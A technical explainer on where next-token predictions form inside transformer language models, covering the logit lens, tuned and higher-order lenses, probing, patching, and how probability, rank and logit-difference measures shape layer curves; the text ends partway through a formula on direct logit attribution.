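# Where in the Layers of a Language Model Next-Token Decisions Form: The Logit Lens and Related Methods

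## How a language model turns its layers into a next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of similar layers, from a dozen in a small older model to several dozen in a large recent one. The model produces its prediction only after the last layer, but researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, want to know how the prediction forms in earlier layers. For example, if a model continues a French sentence with "la" rather than "le", they want to know at which layer "la" began to score higher. Since 2020 a common tool for this has been the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to the state after an earlier layer. Researchers usually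 show the results as a heatmap over layers and token positions. A layer curve plots one token's score at each layer for a single position. Reading such a curve requires knowing how a layer changes the state and how the output stage turns the state into scores.

### From text to vectors

For example, a capable model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this prompt in a browser tool that introduces beginners to interpretability.

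The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for those two open models. An embedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector for each token of the prompt. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. GPT-2 Small also adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, each token's vector has 2,880 numbers, and information about order enters through attention instead.

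From this point, every token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the view of the transformer that most later work adopts. In this view, the stream is the channel through which layers pass results to one another, and it does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

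### What a layer adds

A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small and 64 in gpt-oss-120b, and the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the state at position $j$, after normalization. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from that state and the form in which it adds the copy to the stream at $i$. The weight $A_{ij}$ determines how much comes from each position. To get the weights, the head computes a "query" vector from the state at $i$ and a "key" vector from the state at each candidate position, takes their dot products, and rescales the results into positive numbers that sum to one. In the Colosseum prompt, a head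 at "of" might put most of its weight on the last token of "Colosseum" and so copy information about the building to the position where the model has to predict a city. The restriction $j \le i$, called the causal mask, means that a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

The MLP works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. In its classic form it computes

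$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where $W_1$ expands the state into a much longer vector, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function (for instance, one that sets negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a common way to think about this. Each entry of the long vector responds to some pattern in the state, and when the pattern is present the MLP adds a particular vector to the stream. A pattern that stands for the Colosseum could in this way trigger a vector that stands for Rome. Many recent models split the MLP into "experts"; gpt-oss-120b has 128 in each layer and routes each token to four of them. The outcome is still one vector per position, which the model adds to the stream.

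Both blocks work on a normalized copy of the stream. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which gpt-oss uses, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In GPT-2 and most models since, normalization comes before each block, so it changes only the block's input, not the stream itself.

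### From the last state to a probability

After the last layer the model normalizes the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. (In gpt-oss-120b that makes about 579 million numbers.) The dot product of the normalized state with the row for "Rome" is the logit of "Rome", its raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

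$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}} .$$

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If "Rome" has a logit 2 higher than "Paris", it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are. Studies of a choice between two tokens therefore often report the logit difference.

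### The final state as a sum

Since each block only adds to the stream, the final state at any position is a sum. Write $h_0$ for the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention block and the MLP of layer $k$ add at that position. In a model with $L$ layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k) = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k) .$$

Each attention term splits further into one term per head. For GPT-2 Small, this gives 144 vectors from the heads, 12 from the MLPs and one from the embedding, or 157 in total without the constant bias terms.

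The right-hand side lets us read out a prediction from the middle of the network. The state $h_\ell$ has the same length as $h_L$, and $h_L$ is just $h_\ell$ plus what the later layers add, so we can multiply $h_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix to see which token would score highest if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring normalization, that the embedding gives "Rome" and "Paris" 1 point each. Layers 1 to 20 add 3 points to "Rome" and 5 to "Paris", and the later layers add 10 and 2. The model ends with "Rome" ahead by 14 to 8, but a readout after layer 20 has "Paris" ahead by 6 to 4. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening page of a university course on interpretability, gives the example "Miles Davis plays the", for which the top token at successive depths changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet".

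The meaning of such a readout is clear at the bottom of the stack. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only embedding and unembedding. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every real transformer contains this direct path as one term in the sum that produces its logits. Readouts from higher layers are harder to interpret, because nothing forces a layer to store its results in a form that the unembedding matrix can turn into sensible scores. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free to carry information between layers. Information in those other dimensions has little effect on the logits until a later layer converts it into a form the unembedding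 matrix can use.

Normalization adds a smaller complication. The state is exactly the sum of its terms, but the logits come from the normalized state, and the final normalization divides by a number that depends on all the terms together. Direct logit attribution holds this divisor fixed for a given prompt and splits each final logit into the amounts that the heads and MLPs added to it directly. Removing a component changes the divisor, so the split is then no longer exact. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the GPT-2 models to run without LayerNorm, which raised the cross-entropy loss (the standard measure of prediction error) of the largest, GPT-2 XL, by 0.03. In the resulting models, direct logit attribution gives each component's direct effect exactly.

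Some of the newest models give up the plain sum altogether. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream of its V4 models into several parallel streams. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams and $F_l$ is a block, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l) ,$$

where $A_l$ sets the mixture of streams that the block receives, $C_l$ distributes its output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. All three depend partly on the input. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) measured what the smaller model, V4-Flash, does with its four streams. A typical block effectively uses about two, and from layer 22 to layer 42 the model mostly carries each stream forward on its own, so there the update comes close to ordinary addition within each stream. A lens for such a model must still combine four vectors into one before it can unembed anything.

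Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi (2026) announced, uses another scheme, called Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes its full form, in which each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, and each layer has its own weights. Layers 20 and 21 may therefore receive quite different mixtures of the embedding and earlier outputs. There is then no single "state after layer 19", so anyone who draws a layer curve has to choose which mixture to decode.

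### Layer and position

Each readout comes from one layer and one token position, so the readouts for a prompt form a grid. A ten-token prompt in a 36-layer model gives ten columns and 37 rows, counting the embeddings. The output stage works in every column because the model computes a prediction after each token of the prompt. At "is", for example, it predicts what follows "The Colosseum is". Only the last column, at "of", gives the token that the model produces next, so one reads a next-token preference such as "Rome" over "Paris" there.

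The information behind the preference may be at a different token position. Because of the causal mask, the states at "Colosseum" are the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "was built by". The model therefore computes any information about Rome there without using the later words, and attention has to carry it to the last position. Lincroft and colleagues show that at layer 20, the state at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a natural next word, so this looks much more like stored knowledge about the tower than a prediction of the following token. A curve drawn only for the last position would not show it.

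### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Whether the model goes on to use what a readout finds is a separate matter, and researchers have other tools for it.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal states, such as whether a noun is masculine or feminine. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from those states. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the property is absent, because the classifier may be too simple to detect it.

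Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". In that context, the state was enough to produce "Paris".

In ablation, researchers remove or neutralize a component, or a single direction in the stream, and measure how the output changes. They may replace the component's output with zeros, with its average, or with its value on another prompt. Zeros can push the network into states that never arise in normal use. To ablate a direction $w$, they subtract the projection of the state $h$ onto $w$ from $h$, which leaves $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$.

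A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out a behaviour. In the textbook example, a circuit continues the sequence A B C A B with C. An early head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a later head uses that information to find C and copy it forward. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate it to see whether the behaviour gets worse, then ablate everything else to see whether the behaviour remains. Few small circuits do well on both tests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour.

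Barez and colleagues stress the difference between information that can be decoded from a model's state and information that the model uses. A state may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can decode those too. If ablating the direction found by a gender probe makes the model choose wrong articles, that is evidence that the model uses the direction, provided the ablation did not damage something else as well. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way. Lens readings are evidence only of what can be decoded. Later layers may displace a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model depends on may never appear among the top tokens.

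## The logit lens: applying the output layer early

In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) ran GPT-2's output stage on the states after its earlier layers and called the method the logit lens. A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had published nearly the same idea in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* They used BERT, which fills in missing words in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. Both methods reuse the model's existing output stage and need no additional training.

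### The formula

For the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ at one token position, the logit lens computes

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell) ,$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalization, with its learned scale and shift, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. To draw a layer curve, one runs the model once on the prompt and saves the state after every layer at the chosen position. One then normalizes each saved state, multiplies it by $W_U$, and plots the score of the token of interest.

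Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula from the model's real logits, which are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big) .$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero. After the last layer, no updates remain, so the readout must equal the model's actual output. If it doesn't, the code has probably saved the wrong state or mishandled the normalization.

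Researchers usually read a layer after both its attention block and its MLP have added their outputs, but one can also read between the two, at $h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell$. If "Rome" overtakes "Paris" between that point and the end of layer 22, then the MLP of layer 22 caused the change in the readout. One can also unembed $a_\ell$ or $m_\ell$ alone, as in direct logit attribution. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) provides code that captures the attention and MLP outputs separately in the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. The plots in *interpreting GPT* number the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 from 0 to 47, while other plots use 0 for the embeddings, so "layer 20" can differ by one between papers.

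Some descriptions leave out the normalization, such as the formula $W_U h_\ell$ in the survey by Barez and colleagues, but omitting it changes the results. Both kinds of normalization divide the state by a measure of its size, which scales all the logits by the same factor. If the divisor is 10 and the normalized readout puts "Rome" 2 points above "Paris", the gap without the division is 20, and "Rome" comes out about 485 million times as probable instead of 7.4 times. States also tend to get longer with depth, in GPT-2 XL by about 4.5 percent per layer through most of the model, so an unnormalized readout would look more and more confident even if the state never changed direction. Dividing by one number doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but the learned scale multiplies each dimension by a different factor, so omitting it can change which token comes first.

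If a layer adds a large vector that contributes equally to the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", the normalization divisor grows and the gap between the two logits shrinks. The curve then falls even though no layer has raised the logit for "Paris" relative to "Rome".

### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the unembedding directly to a token's embedding mostly gives that token back. nostalgebraist ran the model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token for each position at every second layer.

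In the earliest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense and sometimes a word of the right part of speech or register. Better guesses followed, and the last layers refined them, though not every position went through all of these phases. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout gave "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". After "GPT-3, an", "enormous" and "massive" appeared before the final output. The readouts converged on the model's output even when it was wrong. After "model with 175", the readout changed from "million" to a comma, while the abstract has "billion".

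The top token leaves out most of the information in a layer's 50,257 scores, so nostalgebraist also plotted how each layer ranked the model's final top token. In most cases, this token was already near the top by the middle layers, even where another token ranked higher. All of these observations come from plots of a few texts rather than averages over a large sample.

He had expected the readout to resemble the input in early layers and change gradually into the output by the late ones. He tested this with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To his surprise, the readout already looked more like the final output than like the input after a single layer. From there it moved smoothly towards the output.

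Readers of the post pointed out that this comparison was flawed because KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance, and a readout could be close to both the input and the output. So he compared the readouts with the input as well. They still jumped after the first layer, but far less. The input token lost first place almost immediately but often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Another reader found the jump unsurprising because the embedding contains only one token and the first layer brings in the rest of the text.

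In one of his examples, a prediction forms late while an input token stays visible in the readout. The first sentence of the text contains the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second begins "Other times, when people say plasma". At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma". The embedding at that position stands for "say", and "plasma" ranks low in the readout through most of the 48 layers that follow. It reaches first place only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", however, that token keeps a high rank even after the early layers. This is consistent with the model storing the word there and attention copying it forward late. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for this purpose, but the tokens "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract were not well preserved, which he noted as a problem for the guess.

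In 2021 he published a second notebook that applied the lens to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and the GPT-Neo family. The notebook also examined the attention and MLP parts of each layer. The plain logit lens worked poorly for some models, and he added a variant that helped a good deal.

### Why an untrained readout works at all

The output stage never receives a middle-layer state during training, so we might not expect it to return anything sensible for one. nostalgebraist raised this objection himself. A network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer first rotate the vector it receives. All the information would survive, but the unembedding matrix would produce gibberish until the last layer.

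His answer starts from the residual connection, where a layer computes $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ and $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer adds. If the layer adds nothing, the coordinates stay the same. To rotate the state by a matrix $R$, the layer would have to add $(R - I)\,h_{\ell-1}$, cancelling the old vector and writing the new one at full size. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. The penalty is 10 for ten weights of size 1, but 100 for a single weight of size 10. He argued that these two facts together favour a network that keeps one set of coordinates and changes the state bit by bit.

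This explains why shared coordinates are likely, but it doesn't guarantee them. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University site, generalizes the objection. The final state is the sum of what the layers added, but each later addition depends nonlinearly on the earlier state, so you can't tell from the sum alone what a middle state will lead to. Even a network without residual connections can be written as a sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on all the others. The note concludes that the logit lens can't be assumed valid in advance and has to be validated by its results.

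Some results do support it. Belrose and colleagues took Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, and removed one layer at a time, passing the state through unchanged. Removing the first layer was very damaging, but removing any other single layer barely raised the prediction error. If layer 10 rotated the stream, removing it would leave layer 11 with vectors in the wrong coordinates, and the error should rise sharply. They also compared what each layer adds with the direction that would most quickly increase the loss. The cosine similarity between the two was negative at least 95 percent of the time at every layer, so the layers mostly push the state towards a lower loss. The alignment is weak, with cosine similarities never above 0.05 in size, but even 0.0006 would be unusual for random vectors with that many dimensions.

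Kao and colleagues provide evidence on both sides. They gave BERT unmasked sentences and applied its output layer to every hidden layer. In most of the models they tried, they correctly recovered more than 80 percent of the tokens from the intermediate layers. For example, they recovered "it was s a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" from layer 5 when the input was "It's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements". They could also repeat the layers of ALBERT-large, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer, until it was 50 layers deep, and still recover about 80 percent. But BERT-large did much worse than BERT-base, especially in the early layers, even though both have residual connections and normalization. Kao and colleagues point out that the architecture therefore can't be the whole explanation.

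The layer-removal results also don't show that distant layers share coordinates. Each layer might change the coordinates too little to disturb the next layer, but the changes could add up over thirty layers. Belrose and colleagues found something like this in Pythia 12B when they compared how the dimensions of the stream vary together at different layers. The patterns were less alike the further apart the layers were, and in the models they studied, the last layer often changed them sharply. A sharp change there is a problem for the logit lens because the unembedding matrix is fitted to the last layer's output.

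These arguments do not depend on attention. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) notes that the logit lens needs only residual blocks that normalize their input. The paper applies it to two recurrent architectures, which read text one token at a time and carry a state forward.

### Models on which it fails

GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, was the first known failure. The variant in nostalgebraist's 2021 notebook keeps the model's last layer and sends the intermediate state through it before unembedding:

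$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big) .$$

This variant should help if GPT-Neo's last layer converts the stream into a form that the unembedding can use, and it does help to some extent. But when Belrose and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, they still got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and Meta's OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the input token rather than a plausible next word. This is obvious in a heatmap but not in a plot of "la" minus "le", because the difference has a value at every layer even if both tokens rank in the thousands.

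A readout can also be biased even if it looks reasonable on each prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probabilities from each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B over a large sample of text and compared them with the averages of the final output. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability at every layer. For most layers, the KL divergence from the final average was 4 to 5 bits. This means, roughly, that a typical token in the model's output received between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of its proper average probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though the models are very different in size.

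The logit lens may also be inaccurate for two reasons besides the drift in coordinates. Later layers may add much the same vector on every prompt, and the logit lens leaves this vector out. A few dimensions of the residual stream also have extremely large values at some layers but not others. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate comparisons between layers unless they are removed. Trained lenses, such as the tuned lens, are designed to correct for all three problems.

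The problem persists in newer models. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the failure at middle layers as well documented. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well the logit lens recovers a target concept. At layer 27 of a Qwen model, the logit lens scored 0.002 for geography, while a trained lens scored 0.576. In Gemma-2-2B, the trained lens raised the geography score at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698 but did not fix the failure at the final layer, which the paper attributes to the representation being structured differently there. That explanation can only apply to a state taken before the last layer has finished, because after that point the logit lens and the model's output are the same calculation, and a mismatch would have to come from the code.

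### The logit lens as the first term of an expansion

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, give the method a formal basis. They rewrite a network as a sum of simpler paths from input to output plus a remainder, using jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off after a chosen number of terms. The logit lens is the simplest case. Write $\mathrm{Dec}(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)$ for the output stage. The model's real logits are $\mathrm{Dec}(h_L)$, and a Taylor expansion around the earlier state $h_\ell$ gives

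$$\mathrm{Dec}(h_L) = \mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell) + D\mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell)\,(h_L - h_\ell) + \dots ,$$

where $D\mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell)$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the output stage at $h_\ell$. If we keep only the first term, the one of order zero, we have the logit lens. Everything else goes into the remainder,

$$\delta_\ell = \mathrm{Dec}(h_L) - \mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell) .$$

On a layer curve, the remainder is the vertical distance between a point and the curve's right-hand end. In the invented example from the previous section, the readout after layer 20 gave "Rome" 4 points and "Paris" 6, and the model ended at 14 and 8. The remainder at layer 20 is therefore 10 for "Rome" and 2 for "Paris". The later layers added these amounts, so the remainder isn't noise, but it can't be estimated from the curve up to layer 20. Chen and colleagues state that their expansions are not guaranteed to be good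 approximations.

Keeping more terms gives new lenses. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens does badly, Chen and colleagues got more meaningful tokens from these higher-order lenses. By cosine similarity averaged over 100 sentences, the first-order readouts were also closer to the final logits than the logit lens readouts were.

This better agreement with the output is not evidence that the early state already held the prediction, because the first-order term contains $h_L - h_\ell$, which is what the later layers added. If the output stage were fully linear, with no normalization, the first-order readout would equal the model's output at every layer, even if $h_\ell$ contained nothing useful. Cosine similarity can also be high when the top predictions differ. The readout (4, 6) and the output (14, 8) have a cosine similarity of 0.89 but rank different cities first.

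Another version expands around what each block adds instead of the running total, which splits the prediction among the blocks. Chen and colleagues fitted the weight of each block's contribution to bring the sum as close as possible to the model's output. With these weights, the method reproduced GPT-Neo-2.7B's top token at every position in the phrase "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", with a cosine similarity of 0.993.

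### What a readout claims

The logit-lens readout for layer 20 is exactly what the model would output if we deleted every later layer and connected the output stage directly to layer 20. This holds for any model, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the scores "pseudo-logits" because they are the model's prediction on the assumption that the remaining layers add nothing.

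The shortened model was never trained to predict tokens, because the training loss depends only on the output after the last layer. Later layers may correct, translate or complete what an earlier layer produced. If "Paris" ranks first in the readout at layer 20, the normalized state has a larger dot product with the row for "Paris" than with any other row of the unembedding matrix. This does not establish that the full model was about to answer "Paris", or that any later layer uses the information.

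Belrose and colleagues object to describing a curve as a change in what the model "believes", a word nostalgebraist used in quotation marks, because of the bias they measured. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because someone who knew the direction could bet against the agent and win on average. The readouts from GPT-Neo-2.7B do move predictably. If the lens gives a token too little probability at layer 10 on nearly every text, a rise in that token's probability by the last layer may reflect the bias rather than anything the model worked out from the prompt.

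For some purposes, the logit lens is more suitable than a trained lens. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) chose it to measure how close each state is to a form from which the output stage can read the answer. A trained lens would partly measure what the state will become after further processing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also found an advantage for the logit lens in steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to push the output towards a concept. The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer where the vector is added. In Gemma-2-2B, the layer with the highest logit-lens score was the best or nearly the best for four of five families of concepts, while the trained lens identified such a layer for only one. For analogies, the trained lens's choice was three layers off, and steering there had only 8 percent of the best layer's effect. The paper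 attributes the result to the kind of vector it used, which acts on the output through the model's own normalization and unembedding, the two steps that make up the logit lens.

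## Probability, rank and logit difference as measures of a choice

A lens returns a score for each token in the vocabulary at every layer, but a layer curve shows only one number per layer. Researchers usually plot one token's rank or probability, the entropy of the whole distribution, or the logit difference between two candidate tokens. These measures can produce very different curves for the same run, with one climbing steadily while another stays flat and then jumps in the late layers.

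### What each measure keeps

A plot of the top token is the easiest to read, but it discards every other score. Rank keeps a little more, since it counts how many tokens score higher than the one of interest. However, it changes only when that token overtakes another or is overtaken. If "le" rises from 5 points below the top token to 0.1 below without passing any other token, its rank stays the same.

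Probability changes continuously, but it depends on the whole vocabulary, so "le" can become less probable because "la" or an unrelated word has gained. Entropy, $-\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. Swapping the probabilities of "le" and "la" leaves the entropy unchanged, so it can't show which is ahead. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) computes entropy from only the 256 highest-scoring tokens at each layer. This limits the result to 8 bits, the entropy of an even spread over 256 tokens, even at an early layer where the full distribution is much flatter.

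The logit difference, $\log p_{\text{le}} - \log p_{\text{la}}$, compares only the two candidates. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies moral judgments, extends the measure to groups of tokens. It adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", takes the logarithm, and subtracts the same quantity for the four opposite answers.

A logit difference can rise because the correct answer's logit rose or because the rival's fell. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that an intervention that merely damages the model may lower the logit of a wrong answer the model was confident in, and so look like an improvement. They recommend checking the individual logits too, but still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree.

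### One choice, two shapes

Suppose that a lens gives "le" and "la" the logits below at three successive depths, and that the exponentials of all other tokens' logits sum to $e^{10}$ at each depth.

| Depth | Logit of "le" | Logit of "la" | Logit difference | Probability of "le" | Probability of "la" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
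| 3 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.0008 |

At the second depth, for example, the probability of "le" is $e^6/(e^6 + e^2 + e^{10}) \approx 0.018$. The logit difference rises by 3 at each step, while the probability looks flat and then rises sharply. Between the first two depths "le" becomes about 54 times as probable, but the increase is barely visible on an axis from 0 to 1. The sharp rise comes when the logit of "le" passes 10 and "le" becomes more probable than all the other tokens combined.

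That crossing depends little on "la". If the other tokens' exponentials summed to $e^4$ instead, the probability of "le" would be 0.11, 0.87 and 0.999, and the jump would come one depth earlier, but the logit differences would still be 1, 4 and 7. The probability of "la" also rises at every depth in the table, even though its logit falls further behind that of "le".

Heimersheim and Nanda show the same effect in a patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly while the probability jumps. The rank jumps around layer 15. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda consider logit differences the more natural unit because each component adds a vector to the residual stream. A component can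 easily add 1 to a logit difference, but the resulting change in probability depends on everything else in the stream.

The choice of measure can also change where a behaviour seems to be located. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and found that the last token of the subject appeared more important when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference.

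*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) plots both probabilities and logits for multiple-choice questions. Logits reveal components that push an answer below the average token, which a probability plot hides because both probabilities are close to zero. But probabilities are easier to compare across models, since different models have logits on different scales. They also reflect whether the model is likely to output a given token.

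A token can have a low probability and still be far more probable than an alternative. At the second depth in the table, "le" has a probability of 0.018 but is already 55 times as probable as "la". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. In the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27). Rana takes this to mean that the model had not yet "decided" on a token, but a near-zero probability can't establish that. Rana also patched in states from runs without the prohibition, which changed the answer's probability at layers 20 to 27 but not at early layers. That is better evidence, but it concerns where the prohibition takes effect, and an answer such as "Paris" could still have been well ahead of an alternative such as "London"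 before then.

A late rise in a gap between probabilities can mislead in the same way. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had models count letters in words. They tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one to find the layer at which the model suppresses the correct answer. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 1 logit at every layer. When the two answers together have a probability of 0.001, the gap is about 0.0005, and when they have 0.9, it is about 0.42. The gap becomes hundreds of times larger, although no layer has moved the model from the right answer towards the wrong one. The evidence for suppression therefore has to come from their patching experiments, which did use a logit difference.

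### When a choice counts as decided

Papers that name the layer at which a model "decides" use at least three definitions: the first layer at which the token ranks first, the layer from which it stays first until the end, and the layer at which the logit difference passes some threshold. In this invented case, with "un" as a third candidate, each definition gives a different layer.

| Layer | "le" | "la" | "un" | Top token | "le" minus "la" |
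|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | "un" | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 | "un" | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 7 | "le" | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 9 | "un" | 4 |
| 20 | 11 | 5 | 9 | "le" | 6 |

With a threshold of 2, the decision falls at layer 8. "le" first ranks top at layer 12, falls below "un" at layer 16, and stays top only from layer 20. For a study of grammatical gender, layer 8 is the most relevant, because the later changes in top rank are between a definite and an indefinite article. But the threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of 5 would move the decision to layer 20.

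A token can rank first at one layer and lose that place later. *Darkness Visible* (2026) used a tuned lens to read a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The correct next token ranked first at one or more layers for 47 percent of positions but was still first at the end for only 39 percent, so about one in six correct tokens that reached first place lost it. Wrong guesses are much less stable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) measures a "decision flip rate", the share of top tokens at a given layer that differ from the final prediction, and finds that the models eventually replace roughly 60 to 80 percent of early guesses.

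*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) measures the gap between the layer where the correct token first ranks top and the layer where it becomes final. On questions that require finding the answer in one of several documents, this gap was widest, on average, when the relevant document was in the middle.

The saturation layer is the layer from which the top token stays fixed. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extend the term to lower ranks in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, so the second saturation layer is the one after which the second-ranked token no longer changes. In GPT-2 XL, the ranks tended to settle in order, first before second and second before third. The researchers propose that the model works on one rank at a time and then switches to the next.

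But they found the same tendency, somewhat weaker, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned anything, so ordered saturation alone is poor evidence of a learned procedure. Part of the explanation may be statistical. Among 50,000 random scores, the gap between first and second is on average larger than the gap between second and third, so small random additions change which score ranks first less often than which ranks second.

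### Direct logit attribution

A logit-difference curve has another advantage, which is that one can split it exactly into contributions from the model's components. Take a model with RMSNorm. Write $u_{\text{le}}$ and $u_{\text{la}}$ for the two tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix, $\gamma$ for the learned scale and $s$ for the number by which the final normalization divides the state. Then define

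$$d = \gamma \odot (u_{\text{le}} - u_{\text{la}}) ,$$

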